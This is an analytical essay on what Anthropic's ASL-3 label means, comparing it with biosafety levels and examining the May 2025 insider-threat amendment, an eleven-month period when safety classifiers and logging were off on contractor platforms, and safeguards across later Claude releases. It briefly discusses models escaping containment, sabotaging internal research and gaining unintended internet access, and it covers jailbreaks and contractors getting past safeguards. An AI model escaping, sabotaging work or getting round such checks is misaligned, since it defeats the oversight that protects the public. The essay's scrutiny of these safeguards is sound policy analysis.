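The match is still rough. Risk groups cover the range from harmless to deadly, while a Capability Threshold marks one point that a model has or hasn't passed. Biosafety specialists can also choose precautions for each procedure, as with HIV, but Anthropic chooses a standard for a whole model, so Claude Opus 4 is under ASL-3 whether a customer asks for a poem or for help with virology. The classifier guards, which act only on a narrow range of subjects, and the exemptions for vetted customers partly make up for this.

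Biosafety also uses stricter precautions when a risk is uncertain, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. According to ABSA International, BSL-4 covers some agents that are related to known deadly ones and whose risk of transmission is unknown. For gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows, NIH suggests considering stricter containment until there is enough safety data to justify lowering it. A biologist would not take BSL-4 precautions around a newly found virus as proof that the virus was deadly.

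### A contained model that anyone can buy

The comparison to a sealed facility is most obviously wrong about access. People leaving a BSL-4 laboratory have to shower, and staff must decontaminate all waste before it leaves. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 on sale the day it announced the ASL-3 protections. This had always been the plan. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the policy would not "disrupt availability of our products", and compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. For someone wondering whether they can use an ASL-3 model, that comparison is a better guide than the biosafety one.

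The sealed facility better fits how Anthropic treats the weights. Customers send questions to Claude and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself, much as a hospital laboratory keeps a virus sample and sends the doctor only the test result. Unlike a test result, which can't infect anyone, a model's answer may itself be dangerous, so Anthropic needs a Deployment Standard as well as a Security Standard. The laboratory levels offer little guidance on how to write the Deployment Standard.

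Most of ASL-3 is closer to what biologists call biosecurity than to biosafety. WHO defines biosafety as preventing "unintentional exposure" to biological agents or their "inadvertent release". Biosecurity is meant to stop people from stealing or misusing those agents, and WHO's chapter on it covers inventories, staff, information and physical security. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the model weights would fit better in that chapter than in one on containment measures such as airlocks.

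Biosafety precautions and ASL-3 safeguards tend to fail for different reasons. Laboratory infections are mostly accidents. WHO cites a review that attributed most of them to human factors rather than engineering faults, and it lists causes such as needlestick injuries, missing protective equipment and poor training. People who want to jailbreak Claude deliberately search its safeguards for weaknesses, and one who succeeds can post the method online for others to copy. Precautions that have held up well against accidents might do badly against deliberate attacks, so the long record of biosafety laboratories is weak evidence of how well ASL-3 safeguards work.

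A model that escaped by itself would be more like a laboratory leak, since no outsider would have to steal it. Anthropic listed such an escape among its containment risks in 2023, but it was not the reason for the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4. Unlike a virus, a model capable of escaping might look for weaknesses in its containment.

### Known pathogens and unbuilt models

Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy is weaker at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It described its task as "building the airplane while flying it". Partly for this reason, it left its scale open-ended, while the US biosafety levels stop at four.

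*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a response on the forum LessWrong, raises the same difference: the people who designed the biosafety levels could list specific pathogens. Vaniver accepted the general idea of matching standards to dangerous models and praised some of Anthropic's commitments, but didn't find the policy fully satisfactory. The point about lists is a good one, because a laboratory that orders a known virus can look up its risk group before it arrives, while Anthropic has to train a model and then test it to find out what it can do.

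Biologists have a similar problem with engineered organisms that combine genes from several sources. NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. It also warns that the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. AI developers have less to start from, because nobody can infer a new model's abilities from its training data in this way. The nearest equivalent is probably Anthropic's practice of comparing a new model with the last one it fully tested.

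US policy on the riskiest biological research is also moving away from lists. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that rules released in July 2026 replace frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. The rules cover which research may go ahead and don't set laboratory levels, but they weaken the idea that biology, unlike AI, has a settled list.

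Anthropic also contrasted its scheme, which it expected to revise often, with "the relatively stable BSL system". That was a fair description of the system in the United States, but elsewhere it was already changing, because WHO had given up numbered levels three years earlier. The biorisk specialists Salerno and Gaudioso had criticised generic risk groups and biosafety levels for treating all work with an agent as equally risky, regardless of what the work is or who does it. According to *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, the field is increasingly abandoning the one-to-one link between risk groups and biosafety levels. Even the four US levels now have variants, such as the "BL3 Enhanced" precautions that NIH requires for certain influenza viruses.

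In February 2026, Anthropic stopped writing lists of controls for future ASLs, complaining that the lists had been "overly rigid". WHO had dropped the biosafety levels that inspired the ASLs for a similar reason. It wanted laboratories with little money to be able to choose precautions that suited their own work.

### Who sets the rules

In the United States, CDC (the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) and NIH, not individual laboratories, define BSL-3 in a manual they publish. They call the manual advisory, but CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories, 5th Edition* (2009) acknowledges in its foreword that laws and regulations had made it compulsory in some circumstances. NIH's separate guidelines for research with engineered genetic material have more force. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow them even in projects that NIH doesn't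 fund, or it can lose its funding. In Canada, most facilities that work with pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4 need official authorisation, such as a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada.

The US government tightened its control of high-risk life sciences research in 2026. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful. It also describes independent assessments of some other projects.

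Anthropic defines ASL-3, decides which of its models need it, and approves its own safeguards. In 2023 it required its board to approve any change to its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. This requirement is only an internal check on the managers.

The Hacker News commenter lebovic wrote that there are clear steps for setting up a BSL-2 or BSL-3 laboratory, and that there should be similarly clear rules about what models can do and who gets access to them. Lebovic called the process at Anthropic and OpenAI "murky".

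That criticism is fair, but it makes biosafety sound more exact than it is. The rules for building a BSL-3 laboratory are detailed, but deciding whether an experiment needs one takes judgment, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". Governments also classify some agents differently. Bickell notes in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that some countries put the anthrax bacterium in Risk Group 2 and others in Risk Group 3.

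Biosafety also relies a good deal on self-assessment. The researcher in charge of an experiment makes the first assessment, and the committee that reviews it usually belongs to the same institution. But both follow standards written outside the institution. Many genetic engineering experiments can't start until the committee approves them, and a few kinds also need approval from NIH. Anthropic can change what "ASL-3" requires by revising its own policy, as it did in May 2025 for theft by insiders, whereas a university can't revise the BSL-3 guidance, which CDC and NIH write.

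## The label read as a guarantee that the protections work

Someone can know that an ASL label names a set of protections and still mistakenly take it as proof that the protections work. A hospital choosing a chatbot might see "ASL-3" in a supplier's paperwork and tick the box marked "secure", reassured by the same label that alarmed readers of Axios. Crouse's headline for the launch of Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic "future-proofs" the model with rigorous rules, could lead readers to the same conclusion.

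### The case for trusting the label

For a model to be under ASL-3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to have testers attack the safeguards, and to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent dangerous help from any system open to the public. The company also had to fix jailbreaks promptly and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. It expected to have independent experts test its security defences and to have a sample of its security controls audited.

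Anthropic also publishes much of what it does and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak that worked against its upgraded classifier guards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced that month's rewrite of the policy, says the ASL-3 Deployment Standard pushed the company to build stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also reports some of its own failures. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including a round of tests it finished three days late. A company that reports a three-day delay seems likely to report more serious failures, and in August 2026 Anthropic did. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote after reading the August report that mistakes at least as bad were to be expected, but that Anthropic's decision to disclose them all was a surprise.

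There is also some evidence that Anthropic catches people who misuse its models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But the report covers only people Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many others went undetected.

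### The insider amendment of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed which Anthropic employees the Security Standard had to stop from stealing model weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider. On its policy page, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

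"Sophisticated" is misleading here because the footnote defines it by access, not skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can ask for temporary access. The main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 covers, so anyone who skipped the footnote would think the standard covered all employees.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out did not change the risk much. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, the danger was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally does not require theft.

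One critic, writing the day after the launch, welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had lowered its standard just before having to meet it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had access to systems that process weights, and Anthropic had not explained which systems counted. Those employees might make up a large share of the technical staff.

The critic also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees and still stop the attackers it did cover. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. If the defences can't stop the employee, they may not stop a gang that has the employee's password. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it applies even if every Anthropic employee is honest.

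Anthropic's argument about weapons also depends on thieves wanting the model for weapons. As the critic pointed out, someone might steal the model because it is valuable, and copies could then spread to people with worse intentions.

Because of the timing, the critic also raised the possibility that Anthropic had broken its own policy. It would have done so if it had concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3, while its defences met only the new wording. Outsiders could not tell whether it had, because Anthropic might, for example, have had temporary measures that satisfied the old wording. The critic did not think the stakes were very high for Opus 4 itself, and considered most other companies' policies worse.

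*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* is about the missing definition of ASL-4, but its author called the amendment "a more significant walkback" in the comments.

A commenter writing as a member of Anthropic's staff later offered a partial defence. Their impression was that the company was highly protected against the attackers in scope, and they said it would still treat a theft by anyone else as a security incident. They added that the judgment was not theirs to make and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. A customer who has only the label knows less than this commenter and should be much more cautious about concluding that the protections work.

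Anthropic's reasoning is fairly convincing about amateurs who want a weapon, but less so about theft in general. No released Claude model ran under ASL-3 while the wider wording was in force. Even if Anthropic met every requirement on launch day, the label did not guarantee protection against theft by the employees best placed to take the weights.

The scope has since changed again. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 rewrite requires security against insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives.

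### Eleven months without the classifiers

The insider amendment narrowed what ASL-3 was supposed to cover. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, in which a protection it thought it had was not running.

Anthropic has contractors talk to its models and judge their answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began the month Anthropic released Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model and the first with those classifiers, so it would have affected any ASL-3 model that contractors used on the platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

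The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the flagged conversations never reached any of the company's review systems.

This defeated the purpose of Anthropic's layered safeguards, in which each layer was meant to catch what the previous one missed. Layers help only if they fail independently. Suppose a classifier misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and a later review misses 1 in 10 of those. Together they miss 1 in 1,000, but they miss every dangerous request if a single switch turns both off.

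Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors' checks could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it plans for. It added that such a person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Version 2.2 did let Anthropic relax its safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as user vetting, monitoring and log retention, gave the same assurance. But the companies that vetted the contractors often had weak checks, and the flag had excluded the contractors' conversations from monitoring. The exception therefore seems unlikely to have covered them.

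After learning about the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent in the raw transcripts. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or harmful purpose.

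This is partly reassuring. Apart from the random sample, staff read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests. The random sample was also small for this purpose, since real misuse could look much like red-teaming. If Anthropic drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones, and 35 of the 378 were real misuse, staff would still have had about a one in twenty chance of picking none of the 35.

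Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That fits its view that an attacker would need help over a long period. It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The company then corrected its February report, which it had published while the gap was open. That report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now says the risk in February was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, called this change a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

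It can make sense to raise a past risk rating even after finding no misuse. Similarly, a driver who discovers that their airbag was disconnected all year had a riskier year than they thought, even if they never crashed.

Most of the coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), focused on other parts of the report, so few people who followed the news would have heard about any of this.

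The same platforms had a second failure. After an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any model weights, which the Security Standard exists to protect, but the deployment protections failed. The tip concerned this incident, and The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic first noticed the larger gap.

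### A standard declared and a standard met

Anthropic's ASL-3 models kept their label throughout those eleven months. The label correctly named the standard Anthropic had assigned to them, but it did not accurately describe what was running on the contractors' platforms. Anthropic apparently did not know this for most of that time.

The tests that provide the best evidence for the ASL-3 protections would not have revealed that the contractors' platforms had no classifiers running. People who hunt for jailbreaks attack the classifiers where they are switched on, and the red-teaming that version 2.2 required applied to "generally accessible systems", which did not include these platforms. The lack of a known public jailbreak was evidence of how strong the classifiers were, but not of whether every platform had them.

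The Safeguards Report behind the label was similarly limited. In the glossary of version 2.2, Anthropic describes it as covering the "design and planned implementation" of the safeguards and the evidence for their "expected effectiveness". A company can write such a report honestly before release and still have a misplaced flag in its software.

An audit of the controls in operation is the right tool for finding that kind of mistake. Version 2.2 called for one only as part of the Security Standard, with the findings going to management. For deployment, it relied on red-teaming and monitoring, and the flag had disabled the monitoring as well. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review was to look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with those instructions would check that the right people had approved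 the Safeguards Report, but would have no particular reason to check whether the classifiers were running when a contractor used the model.

To show that it had met the standard everywhere, Anthropic would need a complete list of the ways people can reach a model, and records from each one showing that the protections were on. Someone outside the company would then have to check a sample. The list is probably the hardest part, since the February report mistakenly left out a whole group of platforms.

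thezvi raises the same doubt about another set of controls. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. thezvi's question was whether Anthropic would notice if something worse went wrong.

### Outside review of the chemical and biological safeguards

By early December 2026, outsiders had examined several things closely related to the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, but as far as is publicly known, none had audited whether the safeguards were running everywhere they should be.

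The research organisation METR came closest in method. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages that the company had removed from the public version of the February report. A reviewer with that access could have asked which platforms the classifiers covered, but this review was about AI that automates research.

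MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. That conclusion concerns the model's abilities and would be the same whether or not the classifiers were on. Weber read a report on misuse that Anthropic had found, which is not the same as inspecting the systems meant to detect misuse.

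In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "work towards a practice of" having outsiders review its Risk Reports in full and in public, as thezvi noted at the time. Version 3.2, from April 2026, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested one for the August report, even though that report disclosed the classifier gap. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report, due by about February 2027.

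## Cases in which the readings give different answers

When Claude Opus 4 came out, people could read "ASL-3" as a danger rating, a test result or a set of protections, and find something in the launch to support them. Anthropic was worried about the model, had tested it, and had put new safeguards around it. Some later releases are more informative, because the three readings lead to different expectations:

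| Releases | If the label rates danger | If it reports a measured ability | If it names protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 | Haiku 4.5 is the safer model in general | Sonnet 4.5 passed a threshold and Haiku 4.5 didn't | Sonnet 4.5 has safeguards against weapons misuse that Haiku 4.5 lacks |
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, both under ASL-3 | They are about equally dangerous | They are about equally able | Their abilities may differ widely |
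| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards | Mythos 5 has the higher label, because it has fewer safeguards | They have the same label | Their labels may differ |

### Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025. About two weeks later it released a smaller, cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, called the new model "by this metric, our safest model yet". The metric was the rate of bad behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping with misuse, in an automated alignment assessment that puts a model through many invented situations. Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1.

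Anthropic instead based the label on the risk of helping with CBRN weapons. In the next paragraph of the post, it wrote that Haiku 4.5 posed "only limited risks" of helping with such weapons, and that it had chosen ASL-2 "for that reason".

Some reports presented Claude Haiku 4.5's better alignment scores as the reason for its ASL-2 classification. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude Haiku 4.5 as its fastest, cheapest and safest model* described the scores as "resulting in" the classification, and *Anthropic Unveils Claude Haiku 4.5* described them as "earning" it. Maginative's *Anthropic Brings Near-Frontier Intelligence to Free Users with Claude Haiku 4.5* kept the two results separate and included the words "by this metric".

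Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample to the idea that a model earns a lower ASL by behaving well. Engadget ran the headline *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet*, and Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub that it was convinced the model was safer than previous ones. Several of those previous models were under ASL-2, but Sonnet 4.5 was released under ASL-3.

The capability reading fits Haiku 4.5 better than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports that the company ran automated tests to confirm that the model did not need ASL-3, and concluded that it didn't. This is a finding about the model's ability, though the testing was fairly limited and included no trials with people or sessions with outside experts.

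Anthropic made no equivalent finding for Sonnet 4.5. The *System Card* (2025) for that model says that it "requires deployment under ASL-3 protections", which sounds like such a finding. But a few lines later it says that Anthropic had not determined whether Sonnet 4.5 had passed the threshold, and calls the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on many tests and so needed at least the same protection. It had never determined whether Opus 4.1 had passed the threshold either.

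The individual scores are also a poor guide to the label. The table compares Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which was also under ASL-2, and with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the most capable model it had ever trained:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images (experts average 0.221) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

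On the first task, Haiku 4.5, a small ASL-2 model, almost matched Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) explained in the Mythos 5 system card that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn marks. Haiku 4.5 did very badly on the second task, and Anthropic concluded that it was not reliably good at this kind of work. Someone who saw only the first result would have guessed that the two models belonged under the same standard.

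On the protections reading, ASL-3 consists largely of safeguards outside the model, so Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 should behave much alike without them, at least on ordinary requests. Their test results were nearly the same. Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.38% of clearly harmful requests and Sonnet 4.5 to 99.29%, and each wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless ones. Anthropic noted that it ran the test of harmless requests without the safety classifiers, so refusals could differ for real customers.

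Some launch coverage explained the label as a set of safeguards. Engadget described ASL-3 as filters against dangerous answers about weapons, and thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* described it as extra precautions, mainly classifiers. But The Decoder gave Haiku 4.5 a "low risk classification" and called ASL-3 the category for "high-capability models". That is a fair guess at which models get the label, but it omits the safeguards Anthropic applies to them.

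### Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4, and put it under the same standard. On Anthropic's set of hard programming problems, Opus 4 solved about 40% and Opus 4.6 about 47%. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Sonnet 4, which was under ASL-2. Opus 4 therefore scored closer to the ASL-2 model than to the later model under its own standard.

Programming ability did not determine these labels, so this comparison is evidence only against reading them as grades for general ability. Opus 4 had a clearer lead over Sonnet 4 in biology, but Opus 4.6 surpassed Opus 4 there too, outperforming people even on the one set of laboratory questions where Opus 4 had not.

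The gap is clearer in Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 was well below the ASL-4 thresholds on most of them. Opus 4.6 had "maxed out" most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it lacked the ability and surveyed 16 of its researchers instead. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, because it struggled to manage long tasks on its own and to adjust to new information.

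Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it met the requirements for that threshold. The model already had the necessary security, and Anthropic only had to add a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It also introduced faster detection of cyber misuse and new ways to block malicious traffic. The label remained ASL-3, so a customer comparing only the labels from May 2025 and February 2026 would have missed a large increase in ability and some new safeguards.

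thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing it "as an ASL-3 model" but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. The worry was reasonable, since a staff survey is weak evidence about a threshold this important. By the time Opus 5 arrived in July, though, Anthropic had rewritten its policy and no longer had to choose between ASL-3 and ASL-4.

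### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Anthropic describes them as two configurations with the same weights, so any difference in risk between them comes from the safeguards and the users.

Fable 5 has much broader safeguards. At launch, requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology or chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice saying so. The same happened with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. Anthropic expected this rerouting to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 so that its users can do legitimate work in the restricted fields.

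In the system card, Anthropic applies "ASL-3" to particular safeguards, such as the "ASL-3 blocking classifiers" it uses with all its recent frontier models and its "existing ASL-3 security controls" against theft. The launch post has no ASL label. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it deployed both configurations "under CB-1 capabilities".

Anthropic describes Opus 4 as its first release under ASL-3 protections, and it later sold Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 under the same standard. More than a year after Opus 4, at least one newsletter wrongly called the June 2026 release the first public ASL-3 deployment. That release was the first to let the public use a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Someone who thinks of ASL-3 as a level of power could easily confuse this milestone with the first ASL-3 release.

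The matching wording for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counts against the danger reading, at least if "danger" means the risk from a model as people use it. It fits the capability reading well, since the two models have the same abilities. It is a little awkward for the protections reading, because the models would need different labels if "ASL-3" named every safeguard Anthropic puts around a model. The label works better as the name of a minimum set of safeguards, to which Anthropic can add others.

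Anthropic added the broader biology safeguards because it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. In one exercise that helps explain this doubt, six two-person teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and all of them could use Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist expertise. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

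Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that a determined and very capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A danger rating would have gone up, because Anthropic believed the risk from new weapons was higher than for any previous model, but the company kept its security controls at ASL-3 while it worked on stronger ones.

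Anthropic has given inconsistent accounts of whether Mythos 5 has CB-1, the lesser ability, which is helping with known weapons. In its summary of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the underlying model's abilities in areas like biology "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". In the system card, it wrote more cautiously that it is difficult to be fully confident, so the company treats the model as having the ability. The system card is the better source because it gives the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

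### How Anthropic describes its newest models

Anthropic has changed its standard sentence about protections several times on the Transparency Hub:

| Models | Released | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 to February 2026 | Deployed "under the ASL-3 Standard" |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Protections "equal to or stronger than historical ASL-3 protections" |
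| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | April to June 2026 | Deployed "under CB-1 capabilities" |
| Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | July to September 2026 | Deployed "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | September and October 2026 | The same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5 |

The spring wording is odd because a company can deploy a model under a standard, but hardly under a capability. Anthropic seems to have kept the old sentence and replaced the name of a standard with the name of a capability. A reader who compared the entries for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could reasonably have concluded that ASL-3 had always been the name of a capability. The wording from July no longer has this problem.

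Opus 5.5, from September 2026, still has an ASL label. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and at the end of that month the Transparency Hub had no entry for either model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, promises "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology" but doesn't give an ASL. It explains that in most Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, and that security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. For a biologist choosing a model, the page is more useful than "ASL-3" would be, because it explains what happens to a flagged question and how to get an exemption.

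The label would not help that biologist choose between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 either, because Anthropic describes both as having ASL-3 protections. Opus 5 has the narrower safeguards that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 has the broader ones from Fable 5, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 might therefore block a question about gene therapy that those on Opus 5 would allow.

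Anthropic also doesn't choose safeguards by test scores alone. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests for new weapons, but other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was stronger, and Anthropic gave Opus 5 the narrower set of safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi thought that the model fell short on the most worrying tasks partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training.

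Even when writing about ability, Anthropic was more definite about Sonnet 5 than about Opus 5, the more capable model. In June, it wrote of Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A month later, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed that threshold. The difference probably reflects how Anthropic drafted the two summaries more than anything it measured.

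Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, a year after clearing Haiku 4.5 for ASL-2. The name "Haiku" means that a model is small and fast, but readers can no longer infer from it that the model has only the lighter safeguards.

### A new label on an unchanged model

If Anthropic changed the label on a model without changing the model, that would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. Anthropic had said it might move Opus 4 back to ASL-2, but apparently it never did. It still lists Opus 4, now retired, as an ASL-3 release, and the Transparency Hub shows no label change for any other model.

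If Anthropic had moved Opus 4 back to ASL-2, someone who reads the label as a test result could still have said that Anthropic was correcting an earlier result. The case would be clearer if Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on a model it had already cleared, perhaps because it was simpler to run one set of safeguards on everything. The model would then be under ASL-3 although nobody suspected that it had the ability. Haiku 5.5 could have been such a case, but Anthropic decided to treat it as meeting the threshold.

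Until something like this happens, the releases fit another reading about as well, in which "ASL-3" means that Anthropic could not clear the model. Anthropic could not clear Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but it did clear Haiku 4.5, which got ASL-2. This reading fits Claude Gov and the contractors' platforms better, since models there kept the label although the classifiers were optional or off.

Anthropic's definition is the main reason to prefer the protections reading, and its recent wording also supports it. If "ASL-3" meant only that Anthropic could not rule out the ability, the phrase "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" would be nearly redundant.
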